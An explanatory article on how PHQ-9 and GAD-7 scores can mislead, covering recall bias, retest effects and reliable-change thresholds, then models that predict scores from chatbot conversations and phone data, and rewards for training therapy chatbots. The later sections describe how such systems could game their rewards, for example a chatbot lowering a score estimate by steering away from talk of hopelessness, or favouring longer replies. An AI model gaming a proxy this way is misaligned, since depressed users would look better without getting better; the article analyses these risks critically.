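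The explanation changed scores in this trial, although interpretation was unrelated to PHQ-8 totals in the survey by Panayiotou and colleagues. The trial is better evidence that explanations can change scores. The survey compared people who had settled on different interpretations by themselves, and those people may also have differed in how ill they were or may not have known how they had answered. Random assignment removes the first problem, and the trial does not depend on people's accounts of their own reasoning.

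According to epocrates, Kurt Kroenke, who helped develop both questionnaires, emphasised in an accompanying commentary that scores should be interpreted together with functional impairment, treatment preferences and clinical judgement. He also called for research on written and digital versions that people complete alone. That is a reasonable request, since people reading a screen don't hear an interviewer stress certain words, and many companies collect scores this way.

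In *Helpful in Thinking Through the Question* (2026), Dorris, Sheldon and colleagues had 20 people each complete the standard PHQ-8, a version with pictures, and a version with pictures and rephrased questions. The average totals were 11.95, 11.00 and 10.60. Sixteen participants preferred one of the new versions, which is a good reason to keep working on them. The study is too small to show whether the design, the repetition or chance lowered the totals. But a developer who redesigns a form halfway through a study can't assume that the scores before and after are comparable.

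### Remembering two weeks

*A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* treats a retrospective answer as the result of a calculation on remembered experiences from a set period. On the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the calculation is roughly a count of days. Few people can recall each of the last 14 days well enough to count them, so many probably estimate. The options also do not fit every count. "More than half the days" means at least eight, but no option clearly covers a single day, so someone who had one bad day has to choose between "not at all" and "several days".

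People's worst and most recent days also seem to influence the estimate more than others. Horwitz and colleagues (2023), in *Peak-end bias in retrospective recall of depressive symptoms on the PHQ-9*, collected daily mood ratings from 4,322 medical interns over two weeks. They calculated each intern's average mood and a "peak-end" score, the average of the lowest rating and the most recent one. PHQ-9 scores correlated more strongly with the peak-end score than with the average mood. This was also true among interns with at least mild symptoms, and for the two PHQ-9 items on mood and interest alone.

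Two hypothetical people illustrate the difference this could make. Both rate their mood daily for two weeks on a scale from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Person C gives a 7 on each of the first twelve days, a 2 on the thirteenth, and a 3 on the last. Person D gives a 5 every day.

| | Average mood | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|
| Person C | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Person D | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Person C had the better fortnight on average but would report the worse one if answers depended only on the lowest and latest days. Real people fall somewhere between that and averaging every day, and Horwitz and colleagues call the bias modest. In *Measures That Matter*, Insel cites their study as showing that PHQ-9 scores correlate only loosely with mood over the fortnight and are mostly determined by the peak and most recent ratings. A modest bias doesn't support so strong a claim, because one set of mood ratings can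 predict scores better than another without determining most of the score.

Müller, Witteman and colleagues (2019), in *All's Bad That Ends Bad*, report a peak-end bias in memories of anxiety. They compare it with the better-known bias in memories of pain, where people can remember a longer episode as less unpleasant than a shorter one because it ended better. If the same bias affects GAD-7 answers, someone could score lower after a calm evening than they would have that morning.

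Studies have produced conflicting results on whether people remember their symptoms as better or worse than they were. *Identifying Symptom Dynamics and Profiles of Subgroups at Risk for Major Depression*, a two-week study of Korean adults, found that retrospective reports underestimated symptoms compared with daily records. Similarly, *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* describes a study in which people's daily answers to random subsets of PHQ-9 items on their phones indicated more severe symptoms than the paper form did. But *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life*, a literature review, summarises a study of depressed hospital patients who rated 7 of 13 symptoms as more severe in retrospect and showed no difference on the other six. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore could not correct PHQ-9 scores for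 errors of memory.

People remember their symptoms well enough for the scores to have some use. In *Screening accuracy of a 14-day smartphone ambulatory assessment of depression symptoms*, symptom ratings gathered on a phone over two weeks shared 58% of their variance with PHQ-9 scores, a correlation of about 0.76. The phone ratings followed different diagnostic criteria from the PHQ-9, so memory may not explain all of the remaining disagreement. Repeated short reports rely less on memory but have other problems.

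An error that stayed the same each time would cancel out when a clinician compared two of a person's scores, but a peak-end bias can vary, because one fortnight may end badly and the next may end well. A service that always gives the first form during a crisis and the last one after an encouraging session could record an improvement that is partly due to timing.

### Answering the same questions again

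A retest effect is a change in score caused by having answered the questionnaire before. People may become bored, recall their earlier answers or learn what the scores lead to. Dorris and colleagues suggest that familiarity might affect certain items, because response times differed between depressed people who had and had not sought treatment. They add that no large study has tested this.

People in Young and colleagues' control group answered twice in one call and their scores changed little, so repeating the questions was not enough to produce a large fall. Over longer periods, though, scores can fall even among people who notice no improvement. In *How much change is enough?*, a study of depression in UK primary care, scores on the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a longer depression scale also fell among participants who said they felt the same, but by less than among those who felt better.

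Retest effects may not explain all of those falls. Some participants may have improved without noticing, and others may have joined the study during an unusually bad spell. A control group that fills in the same forms on the same days can account for all three explanations together, but it can't show how much each contributes. Comparing only users' scores before and after using a product can't account for them.

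The person answering may also have changed their standards, their priorities or their idea of what a symptom is, which researchers call response shift. A man who has been anxious since childhood may consider constant worry normal and mark "several days". After he learns to recognise it in therapy, he marks "nearly every day", and his GAD-7 score rises although he worries no more than before. Similarly, someone who gradually comes to see poor sleep as normal can have a lower PHQ-9 score without sleeping any better.

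In the clinical sample of Panayiotou and colleagues' survey, 47.1% said they had answered by frequency alone, but only 35.4% planned to do so in future, after the first two questions had made them think about the instruction. The share who planned to consider both frequency and bother rose by more than 13 percentage points. Few people chose the "bothered" reading either time, as the researchers emphasise, but the shift between the other two options suggests that discussing a form can easily change how people use it. These were stated intentions, and nobody checked whether later scores followed them.

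The word "bothered" makes some response shifts hard to classify. Suppose a woman with insomnia learns to stop dreading each night. She sleeps as badly as before but minds much less, so her score falls. By the form's wording she has improved, and she may agree, but reporting the change as better sleep would be misleading. Her clinician would need to know both how often she lies awake and how much it troubles her, and a single item can't measure both.

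The stability tests that Stochl and colleagues ran across therapy sessions can detect a response shift that affects one item, such as sleep, but not one that affects every item equally.

### When the score and the patient disagree

A simple way to check a falling score is to ask people whether they feel better. In *Comparison between self-administered depression questionnaires and patients' own views of changes*, Hobbs, Lewis and colleagues (2020) did this four times, two weeks apart, with 554 UK primary care patients who had reported depressive symptoms or low mood in the past year. They found marked disagreement between clinically important changes in questionnaire scores and the patients' own ratings of change.

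*Process evaluation of a stepped-care program to prevent depression in primary care* describes a programme in which practice nurses used the PHQ-9 to monitor patients and decide on treatment. Nearly all of the interviewed patients recognised themselves in their first score, but four felt that later scores did not reflect the change in their mood. One recalled being told that their score had improved and thinking, "Ok, if you say so." Most of the nurses also doubted how well the PHQ-9 measured change.

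Patients can still benefit from completing the form, even if it doesn't improve their depression. In interviews reported in *Monitoring depression with the PHQ-9 in primary care*, patients and practitioners said the form helped them talk about symptoms and made sure someone assessed risk, though some patients said it missed changes that mattered to them. The trial that the interviews came from found no significant effect of PHQ-9 monitoring on depression scores at 12 weeks.

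Patients' reports of change are also imperfect, because to say whether they feel better than last time, people have to remember how they felt then. *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales* compared patients' retrospective judgements of change with ratings collected during the trials as ways of classifying patients in three trials as better, the same or worse. Agreement between the two methods was only fair in two trials and poor to absent in the third. When a score falls but the patient reports no improvement, either could be wrong, and the disagreement is a reason to ask what has changed in the patient's life.

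### How much change is enough

Scores also vary for no systematic reason, so a clinician needs to know how large a fall would be unlikely to arise by chance. The usual answer is a threshold for reliable change:

1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores vary between people. With an SD of 6 points and the PHQ-9's retest reliability of 0.84, the typical error in one PHQ-9 score is 6 × √0.16, or 2.4 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times as large, about 3.4 points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of people whose condition has not changed will have a difference within 1.96 times that amount. The threshold is therefore about 6.7 points, or 7 in practice, because PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers.

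The result depends on which reliability estimate goes into the formula. The table is based on the estimates from the original studies and an assumed SD of 5 for the GAD-7.

| Questionnaire | SD | Reliability | Reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, asked twice | 6 | 0.84 | 6.7 points |
| PHQ-9, Cronbach's alpha | 6 | 0.89 | 5.5 points |
| GAD-7, asked twice | 5 | 0.83 | 5.7 points |
| GAD-7, Cronbach's alpha | 5 | 0.92 | 3.9 points |

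Alpha gives lower thresholds because it doesn't account for reasons a person might answer differently on another day. Those reasons matter when tracking change, so estimates from repeated questionnaires are better. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* uses thresholds of 6 points for the PHQ-9 and 5 for the GAD-7, within the range in the table. A person who starts at 5 on the PHQ-9 cannot improve by 6 points, because the lowest possible score is 0.

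The same paper describes another definition of success, in which a patient starts above a cut-off and ends below it. A fall from 9 to 8 on the PHQ-9 is enough, although it is far smaller than the error in a single score. Services that use only a cut-off, including those paid by results, will therefore count some random changes in scores as recovery.

The reliable change threshold protects only against random error. Among 1,000 people whose condition stays the same, about 25 should still see their scores improve by more than 6.7 points. If the second form came with a new explanation that lowered everyone's score by 2.6 points, the average difference in Young and colleagues' trial, the same random error would put about 120 people past the threshold without any change in their condition.

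Reliable change also does not show whether a patient would notice the difference. Researchers call the smallest change that matters to patients the minimal important difference. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* adapts a measure from drug research, the dose at which half of patients respond. Here it is the fall in score at which a patient has a 50% chance of reporting that they feel better, so half of patients whose scores fall by that amount would not report improvement. The researchers used two trials in which patients rated how they felt compared with when they were last seen, and counted "slightly better" as better.

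In *How much change is enough?*, people with more severe symptoms at the start needed a larger fall in points before they reported feeling better, but the percentage fall was similar across severity groups. If that percentage were 20%, someone starting at 20 points would need to drop 4 points and someone starting at 10 would need to drop 2. Both falls are well below the 6.7 points needed to distinguish a change from measurement error, so a patient can feel a real improvement that the questionnaire can't reliably detect.

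Many studies nevertheless use a fixed threshold. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a study of a digital peer-support platform, defined clinically meaningful improvement as a fall of at least 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. Under the same assumptions as before, about 7% of people whose condition had not changed would score at least 5 points lower on the PHQ-9 because of random error. If a new explanation also lowered every score by 2.6 points, about 24% would.

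Larger studies reduce random error, but not errors that shift everyone's scores in the same direction. With 400 people, the typical random error in the average PHQ-9 change is only about 0.2 points. But if a change of wording lowers everyone's score by 2.6 points, the average also falls by 2.6 points, however many people take part.

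## Predicting questionnaire scores from speech, text and phone data

Many users of mental-health apps never fill in a questionnaire, and others stop after the first one. A model that could estimate their scores from their messages or phone data would let a company track them anyway. This would be useful because missing scores can bias results. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than people who got better, so the remaining scores made the improvement look larger than it was. But a model has to learn from completed questionnaires, including any answers that people got wrong because they misread a question or misremembered.

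### Learning from a week of conversation

All seven of these researchers work for and hold equity in Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. They used data from 3,953 people who completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and exchanged at least 10 messages with it in their first week. For each person, the input was that week's conversation and the training label was their PHQ-9 total.

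The researchers started with Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model. They replaced the part that produces words with a "regression head", which turns the model's internal representation of a conversation into a single number. During training, the model outputs a number for each conversation, and a formula called the loss measures how far that number is from the label, which is the person's questionnaire score. The main version used squared error, so if someone scored 15, a prediction of 12 gives a loss of 9 and a prediction of 9 gives a loss of 36. The training procedure then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this for thousands of conversations.

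A large model can memorise its training examples, so only a test on new people shows whether it generalises. Tieleman and colleagues trained on 3,111 users, used another 420 to choose between versions of the model, and kept 422 for the final test.

Of the users, 81.8% scored 10 or more. To add examples, especially of mild cases, the researchers included 2,413 users who had not completed the PHQ-9 and used estimated scores as their labels. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, estimated 521 of these scores, and earlier versions of the trained model estimated the rest. About 44% of the labels in the enlarged training set were therefore estimates. The average error fell only slightly, from 4.07 to 3.96 points, but it fell from 4.67 to 4.26 when each severity band counted equally.

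The final system averaged the predictions of two models. Its average error was 3.98 points, and its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the actual scores, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation. For comparison, predicting the average score for every user would produce an average error of about 5 points if the scores were roughly bell-shaped. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.88, so a randomly chosen user who scored 10 or more had an 88% chance of receiving a higher prediction than a randomly chosen user who scored below 10.

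| Actual severity | Users | Predicted in the correct band | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 3% | 6.4 points |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 57% | 3.1 points |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 50% | 3.4 points |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 45% | 3.1 points |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 40% | 5.0 points |

The model did worst at the two ends of the scale because its predictions were too close to the middle. Squared error encourages this because, when a conversation leaves the score uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average score of people with similar conversations. Of the 127 people in the severe band, 20 received predictions below 15.

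Tieleman and colleagues also checked for wrong labels by using Claude Opus 4.8 to compare 750 users' conversations with their PHQ-9 answers. The model classified 10.1% of the conversations as contradicting the score. This rose to 33.3% in the minimal band, where a quarter of users had answered "not at all" to all nine items. Some of them may have been clicking through the form to reach the chatbot. But people mostly bring problems to a mental-health chatbot, so a language model given only those conversations may overestimate how unwell they are. The trained model also overestimated how unwell this group was.

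The researchers present their results as support for monitoring depression without self-report, but monitoring requires detecting change, and they tested only one prediction per person. They acknowledge that detecting change still needs testing, and that the 5-point change usually considered meaningful is close to the model's average error. The model is mainly meant for people who don't complete the PHQ-9, but everyone in the test had completed it, so the results don't show how well the model works for that group.

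### Rewarding close guesses from phone data

*TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores from 14 days of phone and wearable data, including sleep, movement, time at home and phone use. The labels came from the PHQ-4, which combines the first two items of the PHQ-9 with the first two of the GAD-7. Each pair gives a subscore from 0 to 6, the first for depression and the second for anxiety.

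In TimeSRL, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes a summary of the two weeks, then predicts the subscore from that summary alone. The researchers expected descriptions such as "one bad night followed by recovery" to generalize to new groups better than raw numbers, which vary with the device and the population.

They had no ideal summaries for the model to copy, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a system makes several attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For a predicted subscore *p* and an actual subscore *y*, the reward was:

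exp(−(p − y)² / (2 × 1.2²))

The reward is 1 for an exact prediction, 0.71 for one that is off by one point, 0.25 for two points and 0.04 for three. The model made eight attempts at each example, and training favoured those whose reward was above the average for the eight. The reward depends only on how close the prediction is to the questionnaire score, so, as Fan and colleagues warn, a summary can help the model score well without being a fair account of the person's fortnight.

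TimeSRL was tested on two datasets, GLOBEM and College Experience. In some tests, it was trained on two parts of a dataset and tested on a third part with different people and dates. In others, it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The table gives the average errors in points.

| Method | GLOBEM anxiety | GLOBEM depression | College anxiety | College depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
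| TimeSRL | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Best earlier method | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Linear regression | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| TimeSRL, trained on the other dataset | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

TimeSRL outperformed the best earlier methods by at most 0.04 points. It transferred well for anxiety, but for depression it did worse on a new dataset than a simple linear regression trained on other people from that dataset. The main comparisons lack a baseline that gives everyone the same score. Such a baseline might be hard to beat on a seven-point scale, and Fan and colleagues note that earlier methods have performed close to baseline on new datasets.

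### The ceiling set by the label

The PHQ-9 has a retest reliability of 0.84, which means that the stable part of people's scores accounts for 84% of the variation. Even a model that predicted this part perfectly would be expected to have a correlation of no more than √0.84, or about 0.92, with the completed forms, because a correlation is the square root of the share of variation accounted for.

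If that reliability also applies to Ash users, even a perfect model would be off by about 2 points on average. The actual model was off by about 4 points and accounted for 45% of the variation, well short of 84%, so random error in the labels is not its main limitation.

Kuleindiren, Rifkin-Zybutz and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Existing Mental Health Screening Methods*, trained models to predict full PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores from shorter questions in a dementia-screening app. The average error for the PHQ-9 was 2.3 points, but the input included two of the nine PHQ-9 items. The researchers acknowledge that their model "can never outperform these questionnaires". A model might estimate someone's usual level of symptoms more accurately than a single questionnaire does, because random errors partly cancel out over many training examples. But when the model is tested against the questionnaire,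 that difference counts as an error.

People's habits in reporting symptoms are a bigger problem because they do not cancel out. Someone who plays down their problems on every form probably does so in conversation too, and a model can learn to predict the understated score from what they say. Suppose depression accounts for 64% of the variation in scores, consistent reporting habits for 20% and random error for 16%, and the three are unrelated. The reliability is again 0.84, because the habits are as repeatable as the depression.

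| What the model predicts perfectly | Correlation with PHQ-9 scores | Correlation with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Depression and reporting habits together | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Depression alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A developer who chose whichever of these models agreed better with the PHQ-9 would choose the worse measure of depression. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, likewise warn that response biases can introduce systematic errors into models. They recommend structured or semi-structured clinician interviews as the best standard but accept well-tested questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 as an alternative.

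### Shortcuts in the DAIC-WOZ interviews

A model can also match questionnaire scores by using clues from how researchers collected the data. The best-documented case is DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews that many research groups use to train and compare depression models. An animated character named Ellie conducts the interviews, and a human operator chooses her prompts from a set of 191. The labels come from participants' PHQ-8 scores.

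In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models on only the participants' words and others on only Ellie's. They used Longformer, a language model for long texts, and a graph-based model that relies on keywords. Much of the same group repeated the comparison on 47 further interviews in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026). The results are F1 scores, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. A score of 1 is perfect, and the score falls when a model misses people or wrongly flags them.

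| Model | Interviews | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword graph | 35, in 2024 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Longformer | 35, in 2024 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Keyword graph | 47, in 2026 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Longformer | 47, in 2026 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

In the 2024 results, models that saw none of the participants' words did better than models that saw all of them. This was possible because a model could infer a participant's answers from Ellie's follow-up questions. When a participant reported a past diagnosis of depression, for example, Ellie might ask how long ago it was and whether they still went to therapy. In one interview, the graph model relied on only four of Ellie's questions and ignored her other prompts, including the one about whether the person had been diagnosed. Longformer's score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 when it had only the first half of each interview, before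 most of these questions came up.

Ellie's questions carry information, since the participant's answers prompted them. But a model that uses these questions will mainly find people whose depression is already known, who least need a screening tool.

The 2026 results weaken the original finding. On the 47 new interviews, Ellie's words were only slightly more useful to the graph model and much less useful to Longformer. All four scores were well below the best results on the original 35. Watawana and colleagues had selected their models' settings on those 35 interviews, which tends to inflate results there. With so few interviews, small differences between published models on DAIC-WOZ mean little.

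Watawana and colleagues also studied E-DAIC, an extended version of the dataset with an automated interviewer, and corrected several labels that did not match the participants' PHQ scores. Their third dataset, ANDROIDS, contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers whom clinicians had classified as depressed or not. Longformer scored 0.98 using the interviewer's words and 0.79 using the participants', so models can still learn shortcuts when clinicians supply the labels.

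Tieleman and colleagues cite the problem with Ellie's prompts as a weakness of DAIC-WOZ studies, but their model's input also includes Ash's replies, and they report no test on the users' messages alone. If Ash responds differently to people who seem more unwell, its replies could contain clues to severity, and the model might do worse with another chatbot. Any system that used the predictions as a reward could learn to exploit the same clues.

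### Whether language and phone data are independent evidence

Some methods rate depression from language without training on questionnaire scores. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), Li, Hussain and colleagues gave general-purpose language models transcripts of two interviews with each of 110 people recruited at a university. One interview asked about the diagnostic symptoms of depression, and the other covered the person's education, relationships, health and plans. The models estimated the score of the diagnostic interview from each transcript.

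The models predicted scores from the diagnostic interview almost perfectly, but they only had to interpret the answers that had produced those scores. Li and colleagues call this a "mirror" evaluation and argue that it tests reliability rather than validity. Predictions from both interviews correlated at about 0.54 with PHQ-9 scores, which were measured separately.

The life-history result is good evidence that ordinary conversation contains information about depression, since nobody had trained these models to reproduce the participants' PHQ-9 scores. However, it is not fully independent, because the life-history interview asked about sleep, eating and mental health, and someone who plays down their symptoms could do so in both interviews and on the form.

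Avoiding questionnaire labels can make the result depend heavily on the choice of model. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to create 880 raters, and applied all of them to the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%.

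Two of these models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked participants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 in their typical configurations. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

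Lin partly corrected this by using the PHQ-8 scores of 40 participants to reset each rater's cut-off. Among the better raters, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of participants on whom two raters disagreed fell from 40% to 20%. But 75% is only slightly better than the roughly 70% accuracy of flagging nobody. Resetting the cut-offs also makes the ratings depend on the questionnaire again.

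*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) scored people's language along dimensions defined from theory, so it needed no questionnaire scores for training. The scores correlated with established measures of depression and anxiety, but those from free text were much less reliable than those from formats such as choosing or writing single words.

What a method learned from and what researchers checked it against are separate questions, and the answers differ between these studies.

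| Input | Source of the ratings | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with Ash | Training on PHQ-9 scores and estimated scores | PHQ-9 scores |
| Phone and wearable data in TimeSRL | Training on PHQ-4 subscores | PHQ-4 subscores |
| DAIC-WOZ interviews, 880 raters | Prompted language models | PHQ-8 scores |
| Life-history interviews | Prompted language models | A diagnostic interview and PHQ-9 scores |
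| ANDROIDS interviews | Training on clinicians' diagnoses | Clinicians' diagnoses |
| Responses in the semantic projection study | Dimensions defined from theory | Depression and anxiety measures |

Evidence on transfer to new groups is mixed. Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews with an automated interviewer and reproduced the main findings, but one correction for over-rating did not transfer well. It reduced the share of people flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had PHQ-8 scores at or above the cut-off. The reset cut-offs transferred better and flagged 37%. Transfer between demographic groups can be worse. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study of depression and Facebook posts by Rai and colleagues, in which the predictions of a model trained on White participants had a correlation of 0.39 with the PHQ-9 scores of other White participants but only 0.13 with those of Black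 participants. A company that reported only an overall correlation could miss this difference.

Lin's raters also responded to more than depression. Among people below the PHQ-8 cut-off, they flagged those with more post-traumatic stress symptoms more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. Across the whole group, the same was true of people who talked more.

Phone data have one advantage over language, because a record of sleep or movement does not depend on how someone describes their symptoms. Training on PHQ-4 subscores loses part of that advantage because it rewards the model for reproducing questionnaire answers. Later events would be a more independent target than a questionnaire score. Fan and colleagues cite work by Adler and colleagues that used passively collected data to look for early signs of psychotic relapse. For depression, a useful test would be whether predictions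 from phone data or conversations anticipate a clinician's diagnosis, a return to work or a relapse better than the questionnaire does. Neither the Ash study nor TimeSRL makes that comparison.

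## Training a conversational system to lower the scores

A chatbot can influence a user's PHQ-9 score, unlike a model that only predicts it, so a company might train one to lower scores in the hope of making it better at treating depression. Each user would fill in the PHQ-9, talk to the chatbot for, say, eight weeks, and fill it in again. The reward would be the first total minus the second, so a fall from 16 to 11 would give a reward of 5. Reinforcement learning would make the replies from high-reward conversations more likely. The company would release the updated model to new users and repeat the process.

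This reward comes late and infrequently. The median user in Tieleman and colleagues' study exchanged 80 messages with Ash in the first week. At that pace, eight weeks would produce about 320 chatbot replies but only one reward. The reward wouldn't show which replies had helped, or whether the user felt better because of something else, such as a new job.

Changes in score are also noisy. Measurement error alone makes the change in one person's score vary by about 3.4 points, and people get better and worse for many reasons. If changes in score have a standard deviation of 6 points, a company needs about 565 completed pairs of questionnaires per version of the chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two versions. Many people never complete the second questionnaire. In *Internet-Delivered Interpersonal Psychotherapy Versus Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral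 Therapy*, a trial of online treatments, 30% of 1,843 participants completed the assessment after treatment. At that rate, each version would need almost 1,900 new users.

A company with a very large number of users could still train a system directly on changes in their PHQ-9 scores, but no published system appears to have been trained this way. This is weak evidence about what companies do privately, since they don't have to describe their training methods. The published systems use rewards that can be measured sooner.

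### Quicker rewards

Some research groups reward replies that look like good counselling, regardless of what happens to the user afterwards. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o score replies from 20 language models on seven principles, such as empathy, safety and support for the client's autonomy. They then used pairs of replies with clearly different scores as training data. Two therapists checked 200 pairs, and one agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 184 and the other on 170, so the scores matched professional opinion about single replies fairly well.

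The best model trained this way beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o itself. When the researchers asked for replies about as long as GPT-4o's, the figure fell to 77%, so part of the advantage probably came from length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length to illustrate how a learned reward can go wrong. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that scores answers may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

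Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, combined five rewards, including relevance and empathy, so that a system would find it harder to exploit any one of them. Part of the reward was for labelling the therapist's emotion correctly, which the trained model did 99% of the time. But the data were adapted from a television drama, and the therapists in them were mostly neutral, so a model could earn much of that reward by always choosing "neutral".

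Developers can use simulated patients to train a system on whole conversations without waiting for real users. One language model plays a patient, the system interviews it, and another model grades the transcript. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used this method at Google DeepMind to train a model to take psychiatric histories. Psychiatrists then played the patients in 60 matched pairs of interviews, and independent psychiatrists scored the trained model higher than the original in 46 pairs, so the skills carried over from simulated patients to human actors. But the trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original. A depressed person on a phone may well give up during an interview that long, even if a psychiatrist playing a patient would finish it.

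Training a system to treat simulated patients is harder than training it to interview them, because the patients must also respond to treatment as real people would. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng et al., 2026) reports that current simulated patients disclose too readily, accept new interpretations without resistance and resolve their main problems in one session. A chatbot trained on such patients could learn that one reinterpretation cures depression. The simulated patients in *PatientAct* are a better test because they become evasive when the therapist approaches sensitive subjects.

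The published reward closest to symptom change comes from *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), which rewards changes in a simulated client's emotional state. The system also earns 0.5 for moving the counselling forward, or 2.5 if the client's emotional value is above 70 when it does. This discourages it from pressing ahead with someone who is upset, but also gives it a reason to cheer the client up first by any means. Rewards of this kind can also be hard to get working. In *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), the researchers dropped a plan to use language models as judges after repeated training failures, partly because they could not create a smooth reward.

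A system can also learn from how people feel at the end of a session. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), the reward for a counselling agent was the fall in negative emotion between the start and end of a conversation. Fifteen people tested it by talking about problems chosen from a dataset, and it earned more reward than the alternatives and gave more practical suggestions. Relief is worth having, but it can conflict with treatment, because therapy for anxiety often involves facing what one has been avoiding, and a useful session may leave the person more anxious that evening. *AI and Mental Health Care*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, similarly notes that a person can greatly enjoy a therapy bot without any reduction in symptoms, and can benefit from one that is clumsy to use.

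Engagement is even easier to measure. In *pH-RL* (2021), el Hassouni, Hoogendoorn and colleagues trained a system to choose which motivational messages to send to users of the MoodBuster app. Half the reward depended on messages and half on how many mood ratings the user entered. The reward counted the ratings but ignored their values, so it did not increase when users reported a better mood. *VITA* (2023), a robot coach, used a riskier reward that added the length of the person's speech to how positive their face looked. A painful but important admission could lower that reward. People may also stop using an app because they have recovered, or open it every day because they have come to depend on it.

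Early behavioural signs seem more promising because they are closer to how treatment works. In *Leading indicators vs. lagging indicators in mental health care*, written for Thoughtful, a venture of the company Spring Health, Dworkin argues that PHQ-9 scores reveal a failing product only weeks after the problem starts. Dworkin recommends checking whether each session moves depressed users towards activities they value and makes anxious users more willing to face discomfort. The company reportedly tends to see better PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores after these changes, but the article gives no data. Even a strong correlation would not show that these changes cause the improvement, since people who are already recovering may find it easier to make plans. A chatbot rewarded for signs of activity in a transcript could also learn to get users to promise to go for a walk, whether or not they do.

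A measure that is sensible for monitoring can be a poor reward. In another of the company's Field Notes, a session automatically counts as weak if the user shows clear frustration. That is a cautious way to find bad sessions, but a chatbot trained on it would learn not to annoy anyone and might stop asking difficult questions.

A model's estimate of the PHQ-9 score is the closest substitute for the questionnaire and is available after any conversation. Tieleman and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could change its strategy when their model's estimate shows no improvement, though they do not propose using the estimate as a reward. A chatbot that kept changing strategy until the estimate fell would be optimising the estimate even without further training. It could lower the estimate by changing the subject whenever a user mentioned sleep or hopelessness, because the estimate depends on what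 the transcript contains.

Because Tieleman and colleagues' model tends to underestimate severe depression, its estimates could also make users seem to improve when they haven't. If a company compared users' initial questionnaire scores with the model's estimates a week later, many of its most depressed users would seem to have improved.

### What a lower score can consist of

The fall in score that a company observes can reflect real improvement, changes in how users report their symptoms, and changes in who answers. In an invented example, half of 1,000 users return the second questionnaire.

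| Users | Number | Average real fall | Added by reporting change | Average recorded fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the second form | 500 | 2 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Leave before the second form | 500 | 0 points | Unknown | None |
| All | 1,000 | 1 point | | 3 points |

The company records an average fall of 3 points. One point is actual improvement, one comes from changes in how users report their symptoms, and one comes from the loss of users who were not improving. The training algorithm uses only the recorded fall, so it strengthens any behaviour that contributed to any of the three.

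Some of the real improvement would have happened without the chatbot. Randomly assigning users to different versions accounts for this, because natural recovery should then be about the same in each group. But one version may still produce lower average scores than another by changing how people answer or by driving away those who are doing badly.

### How a system could learn the wrong lesson

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking a goal:

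- **Regressional:** choosing the highest values of an imperfect measure also means choosing those with the most favourable errors.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the measure to values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** an action changes the measure without a matching change in the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals exploits the measure.

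No published experiment has tested for these problems in a chatbot trained on PHQ-9 change. What follows is inference from how such training works.

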